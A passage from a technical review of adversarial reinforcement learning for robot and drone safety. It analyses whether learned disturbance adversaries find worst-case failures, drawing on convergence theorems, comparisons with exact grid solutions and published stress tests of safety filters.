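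The result is local in two ways. Training has to start near the equilibrium, and the theorem gives no size for this neighbourhood and no way to check beforehand whether a set of initial weights lies in it. The adversary at the equilibrium is also guaranteed only to do at least as much damage as similar adversaries, so a quite different attack may do much more. Wang and colleagues mention that convergence is possible from any starting point if the maximising player's objective is strongly concave, or at least has the Polyak–Łojasiewicz property, which rules out local maxima that are not global. Nobody has established this for the neural networks in question, and even if it held, training would still reach only a local equilibrium.

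Wang and colleagues' equilibrium also differs from the Isaacs equation, in which the disturbance responds to the controller's input separately in each state. Their equilibrium is between two whole policies, and they note that it generally differs from the solution in which the players respond step by step, although the two can coincide in special cases. Converging to their equilibrium therefore does not by itself solve the safety game.

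The implementation also departs from the theorem. The version built on soft actor-critic only approximates the critic's full update, because the full update would have taken about 10.5 times as much computation as a normal one. The approximation takes about 1.8 times as much. The proof still holds if errors average to zero, but the errors from this kind of approximation may not.

The MAGICS simulations suggest that the trained adversary was not a best response. In one experiment, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it within 10 degrees of vertical. One MAGICS controller won 78.8% of 500 games against the adversary it had trained with, but only 67.4% against an adversary that a simplified version of the algorithm had trained with a different controller. A best response would hold the controller to its lowest possible win rate, so another adversary could do better only by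 chance, and a difference of 11 percentage points over 500 games is probably too large to be chance. MAGICS still produced the strongest of the three controllers in that comparison, so the theorem's limits do not mean that the method trains poorly.

### When the worst case has a formula

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the inputs, and the cost is a sum of squares. This is the simplest setting that still contains a contest between a controller and a disturbance, and Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used it to examine the training scheme of Pinto and colleagues. Their examples have one state variable:

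x(t+1) = ax + bu + cd

The controller tries to keep the sum of x² + u² − rd² small, and the adversary tries to make it large. The size of d has no limit, but each push carries a penalty of rd². The controller is u = −Kx and the adversary is d = −Lx, where K and L are single numbers.

For a fixed K, the worst disturbance has an explicit formula:

L(K) = −cP(a − bK) / (r − c²P)

where P is the total cost under this disturbance when the state starts at 1. P satisfies an equation of its own:

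P = 1 + K² + (a − bK)² · rP / (r − c²P)

In the examples, a = 2.7, b = −0.45, c = −0.15 and r = 2.0736. For K = −6.6, the factor a − bK is −0.27, the equation gives P ≈ 54.1, and the formula gives L ≈ −2.56.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fresh adversary trained by a form of gradient ascent against such a fixed controller converges to the best response, L(K), with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. A theorem of this kind is possible because, under standard conditions, every stationary point of the cost is an equilibrium, even though the cost is not convex in K or concave in L. Small steps uphill therefore cannot end at a false solution.

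The result holds only if the controller meets a robust stability condition, which includes r > c²P. The controller K = −4.6 looks fine without a disturbance, as the state shrinks by 37% at every step. But a steady push causes a cost about 1.76 times its penalty, so the adversary gains from pushing ever harder and no finite worst case exists. When Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary against this controller, L kept growing until the system became unstable. For K = −6.6, the most damaging pattern of pushes causes a cost only about 0.91 times its penalty.

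Even a controller that meets the condition can become unstable when the controller and adversary are trained in turns. Zhang and colleagues started the controller at K = −6.6, let the adversary converge to −2.56, then froze the adversary and trained the controller. The controller drifted until the system was unstable. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state x and incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² at every step, which counts in the controller's favour. The controller can therefore improve its score by pushing back less and letting the state grow, which moves the system toward instability.

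They obtained a guarantee by changing the schedule so that the adversary trains to convergence before each small controller step. If the first controller meets the robust stability condition, every later one does too, and the controller converges to the best one with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N steps. This supports the practice in ISAACS and MAGICS of letting the adversary adapt faster than the controller. In simulations with a good starting controller, alternating single updates also worked in most cases, but some schedules with several adversary updates failed.

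*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) addresses systems that are hard to stabilise, for which learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can destabilise such a system during training, bias the sample of states that the controller learns from, and leave the controller less robust than before. For linear systems, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, proved global convergence for methods that use only sampled trajectories, not the system's equations, and bounded the number of samples they need.

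It is doubtful how much of this carries over to a safety test. The odd incentive to let the state grow comes from the penalty on the disturbance, and it disappears when D limits the push instead and the score is the safety margin. But the favorable results also depend on the system being linear. The trolley is linear apart from the limits on its motor. Without those limits, left and right pushes would be equally harmful, both would leave a margin of 0.4, and an adversary that learned either one would give the correct margin. The limit on one side is enough to create a failure and a dead end that keeps the adversary from finding it. A walking robot is even further from linear, because every motor has limits and its feet strike the ground.

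### Discounting, randomness and averaging

Even an adversary that perfectly solves its training problem may not be a best response, because the training problem differs from the safety game. Algorithms such as ISAACS discount the future, use randomised policies, and optimise an average over many states. These differences affect which attack the adversary learns and what the critic predicts. A tester measures the margin in a simulated run without discounting, so M ≥ W still holds for that margin.

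Discounting can make a state that leads to a distant crash appear safe, as it did for the race car. If γ is low enough, this happens even for the trolley, which fails at step 8. With γ = 0.85, the discounted value under the full right push is +0.23, so a critic that had learned this value exactly would classify the starting state as safe. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.12, and the state would be correctly classified as unsafe.

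Discounting can also make the adversary learn the wrong attack. Suppose one attack immediately lowers the distance to failure to 0.1 and keeps it there, while another leaves it at 0.5 for a hundred ticks and then causes a crash with a distance of −0.5. With γ = 0.99, the first has a discounted value of about 0.10 and the second about 0.13. The adversary is trained to minimise this value, so it learns the first attack, which never causes a failure. Running the test for longer, even for a thousand ticks, will still give a margin of 0.1, because training has already steered the adversary away from the slow attack. Raising γ towards 1 helps, though it usually makes the values harder to learn.

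Randomness weakens attacks that depend on persistence. The adversary in soft actor-critic methods is rewarded for varying its actions, so it chooses the most harmful push often but not always. If the trolley's adversary pushes right 73% of the time and left otherwise, its average push is 0.14, which the motor can resist. It causes a failure within eight steps only if all eight pushes go right, which happens in about 8% of runs. A large batch of runs would still reveal that the controller can fail, but a critic that averages over the random pushes would underestimate the danger. In equations such as the one that ISAACS solves, the controller is random too, and its random mistakes lower the estimated margin, so the combined randomness can raise or lower the estimate. A tester can largely avoid the problem by always using the adversary's most probable push.

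The third change is the average over states. In principle, a single disturbance policy can be the most harmful one in every state at once. But a network of limited size that has trained for a limited time weakens its attack in some states to strengthen it in others. Suppose a change to its weights lowers the margin by 0.01 in 99% of the training states but raises it by 0.5 in the remaining 1%. The average margin falls by about 0.005, so training accepts the change. If those few states are the ones where the controller can fail, the change makes the adversary worse at finding failures even though its training score improves.

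Likewise, a reported average adversary gap of 0.01 is compatible with a gap of 1 in one state out of a hundred. A certificate has to hold in every state it covers, and the adversary has trained least in the rare ones.

### A theorem about robust values

A 2026 theorem by Seo and Bajcsy seems at first to give the assurance that learned adversaries lack. It concerns their world-model filter, where an estimated set of plausible predictions takes the place of D, and it states that a robust safety value never overestimates safety. For any controller, any state z, and any dynamics f in the plausible set,

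V_rob(z) ≤ V_f(z)

where V_f is the controller's safety value if the world behaves according to f, and V_rob is the value that results from taking the minimum over the whole plausible set at every step.

The proof applies the inequality from the start of this section one step at a time. A minimum over the set cannot exceed the result for any one member, and this still holds when the calculation is repeated. But V_rob requires the exact minimum, so the theorem assumes an adversary that attains the worst case and provides no evidence that a trained one will.

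Replacing the exact minimum with a learned disturbance gives V_f for one particular f, the dynamics that the disturbance produces. The value under the real dynamics is at least V_rob, and so is the learned value if its f is in the plausible set, but the theorem does not determine which of the two is larger. For example, if V_rob were −0.2, the real value −0.1 and the learned value 0.3, the theorem would hold but the filter would classify an unsafe state as safe.

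Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the learned disturbance and controller "only approximate this game", and that the guarantees hold to the extent that the optimisation succeeds. The same caveat applies to their companion theorem, that the exact robust controller has no controller gap. They also note that the optimisation does not guarantee a global solution, that their network explores only a restricted class of disturbances, and that a poorly optimised network may miss harmful outcomes.

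The theorem also requires that the model's internal state contain everything relevant to predicting what comes next, and that the true dynamics lie in the plausible set. Seo and Bajcsy choose the size of the set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to make the set large enough to contain the observed outcome with a chosen probability. That probability is an average over situations like those in the data, so it isn't guaranteed in any particular situation. The adversary is meant to steer the model into unusual situations, where Seo and Bajcsy expect the set to contain the outcome less often.

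A positive V_rob would not rule out failure, even with an exact minimum and full coverage. The theorem compares discounted values, which can be positive even when a crash is certain, as in the slow attack with a value of 0.13. The values are also averages over the model's random predictions, so a good average can include some outcomes that end in failure.

The learned value can also fall below V_rob, which makes the filter too cautious. This can happen because training penalises disturbances outside the plausible set but does not prevent them.

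## Comparisons with exactly solved problems

For systems with up to about six state variables, researchers can solve the safety game on a grid and see how often a learned adversary misses a failure. Hsu and colleagues did this in detail for the five-variable race car they used to test ISAACS.

### A race car, cell by cell

The simulated car is half a metre long and drives on a road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles. The exact solution uses a grid of about 91 million cells and takes up 0.7 gigabytes. The ISAACS critic has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the grid has cells. Hsu and colleagues evaluated the critic in every cell. They also simulated runs from every cell, in which they could replace either learned policy with the exact one.

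Comparing the critic with the exact values requires no runs. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% (unsafe states that it labelled safe) and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. A weak controller lowers the critic's estimates and can hide the effect of a weak adversary, so these rates alone are not enough to conclude that the method errs on the side of caution.

Hsu and colleagues measured the learned controller's weakness by running it against the exact disturbance. It failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states, from which the exact controller succeeds.

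The relevant comparison for the adversary keeps the learned controller and changes only the disturbance. In 12% of the states where the controller fails against the exact disturbance, a run against the learned adversary ends safely, so a tester who had only the learned adversary would wrongly pass those states. This error rate cannot be inferred from the critic's 1.4%.

Such misses may barely change the overall safe rate. If a controller actually failed from 20% of the starting states, testing it with an adversary that missed 12% of those failures would still give a failure rate of 17.6%. But a safety filter must classify each state individually, and Hsu and colleagues' plots show errors along the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's decision matters most.

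The exact disturbance is also computed against a perfect controller, so it is not quite the worst case for the learned one. From a truly safe state, a perfect controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does, and nothing directs the exact disturbance towards the learned controller's mistakes. A best response to the learned controller might make it fail from more than 10.4% of the safe states. That figure is therefore a minimum, as is the number of failing states that the learned adversary misses.

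Hsu and colleagues also found that training with a larger disturbance bound produced a more robust controller. Over 400 random starts, the controller trained with the largest bound had a safe rate close to the exact controller's. Hsu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the adversary approximates the worst case. This evidence is indirect, because a controller can learn a good defence from an adversary that still misses some attacks.

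### A pursuit game with six variables

Teoh and colleagues compared MADR, ISAACS and the original DeepReach on a game between two wheeled robots, each described by its position and heading. The evader represents the controller and the pursuer represents the disturbance. Both robots move at 0.5 metres per second and can turn equally fast. The pursuer wins if it gets within 0.36 metres of the evader in three seconds.

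According to the exact solution, 7.51% of the examined states are unsafe, meaning that the evader cannot be sure of escaping from them. MADR estimated this share at 7.82%, DeepReach at 4.60% and ISAACS at 0.37%. Even if every state ISAACS flagged was truly unsafe, it missed about 95% of the unsafe states.

The paper also scores the overlap between each method's result and the exact one, dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union. ISAACS's score of 0.928 fits the overlap of the safe sets. These cover more than 90% of the states under every method, so they overlap heavily even when a method misses nearly all of the unsafe set. The score cannot be the overlap of the unsafe sets, because their volumes limit that to about 0.05 for ISAACS, compared with about 0.61 for DeepReach and 0.96 for MADR. Teoh and colleagues also write that MADR comes within 0.03% of the exact solution,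 but the volumes differ by 0.31 percentage points, or about 4% of the unsafe set. MADR's error is mostly on the cautious side.

ISAACS did far worse here than on the race car, and it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the algorithm. Teoh and colleagues trained ISAACS themselves, with the same type of network and number of training iterations as MADR, whereas Hsu and colleagues had used smaller networks and their own settings. ISAACS also learns a discounted margin with no time limit, while the exact solution covers three seconds. Discounting makes states look safer than they are.

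In a second test, every evader played every pursuer from 100 starting states that are only just safe, with a value between 0 and 0.1 in the exact solution. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in capture. "MADR-FOLLOW" is the MADR pursuer with an added rule to stay close when it finds no way to win.

| Evader | Exact pursuer | MADR | MADR-FOLLOW | DeepReach | ISAACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
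| Exact | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| MADR | 17 | 17 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepReach | 71 | 58 | 70 | 45 | 63 |
| ISAACS | 60 | 55 | 56 | 20 | 32 |

The ISAACS pursuer caught the ISAACS evader in 32% of runs, but the exact pursuer caught it in 60%. A tester who relied on the co-trained adversary would have reported a safe rate of 68% for a controller whose worst-case safe rate is 40% at most. DeepReach's pursuer caught its own evader in 45% of runs, and the exact pursuer caught it in 71%. MADR's pursuer and the exact pursuer each caught MADR's evader in 17% of runs.

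An adversary's success against one controller is a poor guide to how well it will test another. The ISAACS pursuer caught DeepReach's evader in 63% of runs, close to the exact pursuer's 71%, but it achieved only about half of the possible captures against its own evader. Training against this pursuer may have helped that evader, although the pursuer also did poorly against MADR's evader, which had not trained against it.

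The exact evader should never be caught from these states, but it lost 10% of its runs. The grid spacing and the simulation's step size both introduce errors, which matter when the margin is so small. MADR's 17% is therefore hard to distinguish from the exact evader's 10%, particularly with only 100 runs. The difference between 32% and 60% is too large for chance to explain easily. None of these percentages is a failure rate for the game as a whole, because all the runs started at the edge of the safe set.

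### A second group tests MADR

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (*ConDR*, 2026) ran the released MADR code on a similar game, in which one aircraft tries to avoid another for one second. Only the relative position and heading matter, so they could solve the game exactly with three variables and 81 grid points along each axis. They trained the networks on both this version and a six-variable version that describes each aircraft separately. The three-variable solution supplied the correct answers for both.

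MADR labelled 2.7% of the unsafe states as safe in the three-variable game and 2.0% in the six-variable game. DeepReach missed 0.2% and 1.2%, respectively. MADR overestimated the value in roughly half of all states, as expected from a training loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Givens and colleagues' own method, ConDR, trains the network to err on the low side, and it missed less than 0.1% of the unsafe states in each game.

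The overlap between MADR's unsafe set and the exact one was 0.95 with three variables and 0.93 with six, roughly in line with the limit of 0.96 that follows from Teoh and colleagues' volumes. But Givens and colleagues were testing a rival's method under their own settings, and trained it for 15,000 epochs on the six-variable game, while Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 for theirs.

They also used each learned value as a safety filter for an aircraft that otherwise flew straight ahead, starting from states that the exact solution confirmed as safe. A simple pursuer always turned towards the aircraft as sharply as possible, while a learned pursuer took its actions from a DeepReach network. In the three-variable game without a filter, 17.8% of runs ended in a collision with the simple pursuer and 21.5% with the learned one. The MADR filter reduced these rates to 9.0% and 17.2%, so testing only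 against the simple pursuer would have understated the filter's collision rate by about half.

ConDR had almost no collisions in the three-variable game. In the six-variable game, 7.8% of its runs against the learned pursuer ended in a collision, although it misjudged only 0.06% of the unsafe states. A filter has to steer away from danger as well as recognise it, and the steering depends on the slope of the learned value, which can be wrong even where the value has the right sign. Givens and colleagues did not use the exact pursuer in these runs, so the worst-case collision rates may be higher.

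Where the errors occur also matters. *From Space to Time* (2025) reports that a drone with a learned filter crashed slightly more often than expected. It suggests that the filter's extra caution made the drone hover higher, where the filter's learned value was farther from the exact one.

### Computing the best response itself

All these comparisons use a disturbance that is optimal against a perfect controller, or a learned substitute for it. In their pendulum study, Oh and colleagues instead used the best response to the controller under test, which included a safety filter called a Q-CBF, short for a control barrier function based on a critic. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies

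min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where Q is the value after the controller picks u and the disturbance picks d. The function β sets how much of the present safety value must remain after one tick. With β(V) = 0.9V, for example, the value may fall by at most 10% per tick. The robot therefore starts to correct its course well before the value reaches zero, while an ordinary switching filter waits until the last moment.

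Searching for the worst disturbance d at every time step would take too long on a large system, so a learned adversary supplies it. Unlike the adversary in ISAACS, this one chooses its disturbance after observing the controller's action. Oh and colleagues trained it against controllers saved from several training runs, to prepare it for unusual actions that the filter might evaluate. If it fails to find the worst disturbance, the left-hand side of the condition is too large and the filter may allow an unsafe action. Oh and colleagues prove that the filter's condition also holds for adversaries with slightly different weights, provided that the learned one is the most harmful among them, but the condition could still fail for a very different adversary.

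On the pendulum, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one. Oh and colleagues then simulated 20 runs that started near the edge of the learned safe set, using the best-response disturbance to the filtered controller. The pendulum stayed within 60 degrees of upright in all of them.

This is the right kind of test, but it was an easy one. The disturbance could accelerate the pendulum at most a tenth as strongly as the controller could. Two comparison filters with hand-designed formulas also had no failures, although one of the formulas isn't valid under the experiment's control limits. Their runs started from smaller safe sets, which made their task easier. With no failures in 20 runs, a true failure rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. The paper also doesn't report how the learned adversary performed against the same frozen controller, so the adversary gap remains unmeasured,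 even though a grid could have measured it on this system.

Oh and colleagues then applied the same filter to their simulated four-legged robot. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the Q-CBF, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. No exact solution was available, so they tested all three against the learned adversary that the Q-CBF uses to predict disturbances. The test therefore used the pushes that the Q-CBF was designed to handle. It handled them much better than the switching filter did, but another adversary might find pushes that neither the filter's design nor the test covered.

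### Training against exact disturbances

An exact solution can also replace the learned adversary during training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called HJARL in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*. They solved the game on a grid beforehand and used the resulting disturbances to train a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning. For a drone, they prepared solutions for 21 disturbance limits and drew one for each run, gradually moving from weak to strong to avoid overwhelming the controller at the start.

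Hu and colleagues' first test was a four-variable game in which a defender (the controller) has to catch an attacker (the disturbance) before it reaches a target. Like MADR's pursuer, the attacker that followed the exact solution did poorly where the value was nearly flat. It stood still when a perfect defender was certain to win. They kept it moving towards the target by adding a second solution, for an attacker with no defender.

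Defenders trained with HJARL or against the population of adversaries of Vinitsky and colleagues won from roughly the starting positions that the exact solution predicts. The defender trained against the single learned adversary of Pinto and colleagues lost from some positions where it should have won. In this small game, a varied set of learned adversaries was about as good for training as the exact adversary, though HJARL's critic matched the exact solution better.

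The drone has 12 state variables, too many for a grid. Hu and colleagues therefore solved a six-variable model of its rotation on a grid and applied the resulting disturbances to the full drone. They measured how many steps, out of 1,000, the drone flew before crashing. A controller trained with no adversary lasted an average of 968 steps under random disturbances, longer than any of the others, but only 287 under disturbances from the grid solutions. The controllers trained against learned adversaries did no better under the grid disturbances, at 253 and 257 steps, while HJARL's lasted 702.

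These figures show how misleading a test with random disturbances can be, but they probably exaggerate HJARL's advantage, because it had trained on disturbances from the same solutions. These disturbances were also not the worst case for the real 12-variable problem, because they were optimal for a model that left out the drone's position and speed, and their strength varied at random from run to run.

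Trials with two small wheeled robots showed the same limitation. The full six-variable solution would have taken about 120 gigabytes, so the attacker followed a three-variable solution that ignored the defender. The HJARL defender caught the attacker in six of seven games, the single-adversary defender in four, and the population defender in five. When a person drove the attacker, the three defenders together won 9 of 21 games, down from 15. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an exact solution to a simplified problem can be a weaker adversary than a human driver.

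### From small systems to large ones

Success on a small system is weak evidence that the same method will work on a larger one. Teoh and colleagues tested MADR and ISAACS on a simulated drone with 13 state variables that had to fly past a pillar in the wind. Over 100,000 runs, MADR kept the drone safe in 98.9% and ISAACS in 86.6%. Both figures may be higher than the true worst-case safe rates, because there was no exact worst-case disturbance to test against.

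In another of their simulations, with two drones and 20 state variables in total, the apparent safety of MADR's evader depended on which pursuer it faced. DeepReach's pursuer never caught it in 100 runs, and a pursuer that planned by sampling possible actions caught it once. MADR's own pursuer caught it four times, or seven with the follow rule.

Longer runs can also reveal weaknesses that don't appear in short ones. In the three-second game, MADR's pursuer caught the exact evader as often as the exact pursuer did. But when Teoh and colleagues ran the policies on real wheeled robots for up to 500 seconds, the exact pursuer took 31 seconds on average to catch the exact evader, while MADR's took 84. Adding the follow rule cut MADR's average to 37 seconds. On real drones, the rule raised the share of a three-minute flight that the pursuer spent in a capturing position from 11.6% to 26.4%. Tests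 without the follow rule would have made both evaders look harder to catch than they were.

Feng and colleagues explain why methods such as ISAACS may have particular trouble with long horizons. The critic learns from its own estimates while both policies keep changing, so an error near the end of a run can spread back to the beginning. To address this, they train backwards from the final time in short stretches, freezing each stretch before starting on the one before it.

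Results from Givens and colleagues give a rough indication of how accuracy changes with the number of variables. For each network, they measured how far the learned value violates the safe side of the game's equation at 200,000 random points, and calculated a bound that should hold at 99% of points. The bound rose from 0.056 with three variables to 0.327 with 13 for MADR, from 0.018 to 0.231 for DeepReach, and from 0.004 to 0.158 for ConDR. These increases can't be attributed to dimension alone, because the systems differ in other ways and the 13-variable drone had no disturbance. Still, the results give no reason to expect accuracy with three variables to carry over to 13.

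The same drone shows that a learned filter can fail on a problem where no one can check it against a grid solution. The drone crashed in 8.5% of runs with no filter, 7.9% with MADR's filter and 5.2% with ConDR's. Some of the starting states may have made a crash unavoidable, but all the filters were tested from the same states, so at least a third of the crashes under MADR's filter could have been avoided.

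Small systems can show which tests come close to the exact worst case, even if accuracy on them does not carry over to larger systems. In the six-variable pursuit game, a tester without the exact solution could have used a pursuer from another method. One such pursuer, MADR-FOLLOW, caught the ISAACS evader in 56% of runs, close to the exact pursuer's 60% and far above the 32% for the pursuer the evader had trained against. MADR-FOLLOW also caught DeepReach's evader in 70% of runs, compared with 71% for the exact pursuer.

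## Attacks by newly trained adversaries

On systems too large for an exact solution, such as a walking robot, a newly trained adversary can at least show that the co-trained one was weak. Both attack the frozen controller from the same starting states, but the new one has an advantage because the controller has never trained against it. If the safe rate is lower under the new adversary, the co-trained one missed failures and overstated the safe rate by at least the difference. If the two rates agree, the result is inconclusive.

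### A stress test of the gameplay filter

Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on four control schemes for a simulated four-legged robot: the ordinary walking policy, the learned fallback controller on its own, and two filters that switch between them. The gameplay filter switches according to its simulated matches, and the critic filter switches when the critic's estimate falls below a threshold. At every tick, the adversary set six numbers that determined a force of up to 50 newtons, its direction and the point on the torso where it acted.

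The table gives the safe rate in percent over 1,000 games for each pairing. The first four columns are for adversaries trained against one particular scheme. The last two are for random disturbances, drawn from all of D or only from its extreme points.

| Scheme under attack | Fallback's adversary | Walking policy's adversary | Gameplay filter's adversary | Critic filter's adversary | Random | Random extremes |
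|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | 37 | 38 | 17 | 44 | 88 | 85 |
| Walking policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gameplay filter | 42 | 35 | 3 | 45 | 84 | 89 |
| Critic filter | 37 | 34 | 10 | 44 | 86 | 86 |

Under random disturbances, the gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84 to 89% of games. Adversaries trained against the other schemes cut this to 35 to 45%, and the one trained against the filter itself cut it to 3%. The starting states and D were the same, so the differences came only from the choice of pushes. Random pushes from the extremes of D did about as much harm as other random pushes, which suggests that timing and direction matter more than force.

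Nguyen and colleagues overstate the gameplay filter's robustness when they write that only its own adversary exploits it. The robot also fell in more than half of the games against each of the other three adversaries.

The 3% safe rate is close to the worst case for these starting states, because a best response could lower it by at most three more percentage points. A higher measured rate leaves more room for error. The critic filter had a safe rate of 44% against its own adversary, so its worst-case rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 44%.

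The critic filter's worst-case safe rate was at most 10%, because it survived only 10% of games against the gameplay filter's adversary. The adversary trained against the critic filter was the least harmful to it of the four. The fallback controller survived 37% of games against its own adversary but only 17% against the gameplay filter's. Testing these two controllers only against their own adversaries therefore overstated the worst-case safe rate by at least 34 points for the critic filter and 20 for the fallback controller. With 1,000 games per pairing, differences of more than about four points are unlikely to be due to chance.

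Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter's adversary had to learn better attacks because the filter was robust, and that these attacks then worked on the other schemes too. This is plausible, partly because both filters rely on the same fallback controller. But the walking policy was by far the easiest target, and the adversary trained against it did roughly as much damage to the other schemes as the adversaries trained against the fallback controller and the critic filter. Luck may explain the result just as well. Nguyen and colleagues report one adversary per scheme and do not say how long they trained each one or how many attempts they made, so another run against the critic filter might have found the stronger attack.

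In the same column, the gameplay filter survived 3% of games against the adversary newly trained against it, while the fallback controller alone survived 17%. Against the other three learned adversaries, the filter did about as well as the fallback. A filter that predicted the worst disturbance correctly would let the walking policy act only where the fallback could still recover, so it should survive at least as often as the fallback alone against any adversary. The new adversary had probably found pushes that the filter's built-in adversary did not predict, so the filter left the walking policy in control for too long. The separate controller that holds the final stance could also have contributed.

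### Training 2,328 attackers per controller

If a single training run can be unlucky, the obvious remedy is to train more adversaries. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 adversaries for each controller, whereas earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200. They tested six methods of training robust controllers on three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

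Their attackers do not push the robot. They alter each number that the controller observes by up to a fixed amount, and the measure of success is the robot's total reward, not its safe rate. The attackers are of three kinds:

- SA-RL trains a policy that outputs the altered observation directly.
- PA-AD trains a policy that picks a harmful action, then calculates which alteration will bring the controller closest to taking it.
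- Robust SARSA trains only a network that estimates the value of the controller's actions, and looks for alterations that lead to bad ones.

There were 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA attackers. Attackers of the same kind differed in learning rate, other training settings and random seed.

Andam and colleagues tested whether good attack settings carry over from one controller to another by running 432 PA-AD settings against all six kinds of controller. For each kind of controller, they listed the strongest 5%, or about 22 settings. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four settings in common would score 4/40, or 0.1.

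The overlap was low, so a tester who reuses the settings that worked best in another study is likely to get a weak attack and an overly favourable result. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because retraining with the same settings and a new seed could also change which attackers perform best.

The kind of attack also mattered. PA-AD accounted for more than half of the attackers but produced the lowest score in only one of the 18 combinations of training method and robot. Robust SARSA had the fewest attackers and the shortest training, but it produced the lowest score in ten of the 18.

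One of the walkers had trained alongside a PA-AD adversary and scored 5,781 undisturbed. The strongest SA-RL attacker lowered its score to 4,701, the strongest PA-AD attacker to 3,737, and Robust SARSA to 1,624. Someone who had trained only the 600 SA-RL attackers might reasonably have stopped searching and reported a loss of less than a fifth.

The way testers summarise the results can also change the conclusion. Andam and colleagues compared five controllers under the 432 PA-AD attacks. Only one controller never scored near zero, but the mean and the median both ranked a different controller first, even though it sometimes failed catastrophically. They recommend reporting the minimum score together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average score over the worst few percent of attackers.

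Even CVaR depends on what share of the worst attackers the tester averages over. On the walker, the paper's own training method, Advis, beat a rival, SA-Reg, when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-Reg was ahead when it covered a larger share.

The minimum is the relevant number for certification because a certificate has to cover every disturbance in D. An average over attackers depends on which attackers the tester included, so adding a hundred weak ones would raise it without making the controller safer.

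The minimum in this study may still be too optimistic. Andam and colleagues trained several versions of each controller, kept the one that did best against the full set of attacks, and reported its results against those same attacks. New attackers might do more damage to the chosen version.

Testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or nearly 1,400 per method. To see whether a search with less computation would work as well, Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings for Robust SARSA and compared the results with a full grid search, which tries every combination on a fixed list. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid search did, but the larger ones came closer.

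Simple probability gives an idea of how many draws a tester needs. If 5% of the possible settings produce a strong attack, the chance that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of settings produce strong attacks, the chance that a random search includes at least one of them is 30% for 7 draws, 51% for 14, 76% for 28 and 94% for 56. A few dozen random draws are a reasonable substitute for the full grid, as long as the range of settings contains strong attacks at all. If such settings are rarer, the search has to be longer. If only 1% of settings produced strong attacks, 56 draws would include one just 43% of the time.

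These figures should not be applied directly to gusts and pushes. An altered observation can do harm only by misleading the controller, whereas a push moves the robot's body whatever the controller does. The best physical attacks may therefore differ less from one controller to the next, and in Nguyen and colleagues' test the learned pushes did work against controllers they were not trained on. The sensitivity to training settings and luck probably does carry over, since in both cases the adversary is usually a policy that learns by trial and error against a frozen controller.

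### Tests that are too easy

Surviving an attack is informative only if the attack could have done damage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method called RACER in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, and they used a sound kind of test to evaluate it. They froze each trained controller, continued to optimise an adversary against it, and measured the controller's total reward under the resulting attack. RACER had the highest average total reward in all four tasks.

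In one of these tasks, a cart has to balance a pole for 500 steps. RACER scored 498.5 under attack, the same as a conventional controller scored without one, so the adversary did almost no harm. Wu and colleagues had limited its force to 0.005, compared with 1 in the other tasks, because larger forces can make training collapse in sensitive tasks. The limit is sensible for training, but it was not based on the disturbances a real cart might meet.

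Two rival methods scored only 238 and 301 on the same task. But their adversaries used the controller's own inputs instead of the small forces on the pole, so the two methods may have been tested against a much harsher D.

On another task, where a one-legged robot has to stand, RACER averaged 190 and the original robust adversarial method 153. The standard deviations over five training runs were 191 and 112, so the difference could easily be chance. Like an average over attackers, an average over runs can also hide a failure, such as one controller that always falls when the other four do well.

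Random disturbances are another weak baseline. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to keep a small simulated aircraft on a set path. Their adversary altered six coefficients of the aerodynamic model, three for the forces on the aircraft and three for the moments that turn it. Flight data determined how large the alterations could be and how fast they could change. Marquis and colleagues report that the resulting controller was more robust than controllers trained with random alterations.

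This suggests that training against the adversary worked better than training against random disturbances. It does not show that the adversary was close to the worst case, because random disturbances can be very weak, especially when there is a limit on how fast they change.

Suppose a coefficient needs at least ten steps to move from its normal value to its limit. At 0.04 seconds per step, an adversary can move it to the limit in 0.4 seconds and hold it there. A random process that moves the coefficient up or down by a full step each time needs about 100 steps on average, or four seconds, to reach either limit, and the coefficient then drifts away. An adversary could be far more harmful than this random process and still miss the most dangerous combination of six coefficients.

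The aircraft's adversary also had limited information. It received the tracking errors and its own current alterations, but not the controller's commands. The most harmful alteration may depend on those commands. For example, a certain alteration might do the most harm when the rudder is already near its limit.

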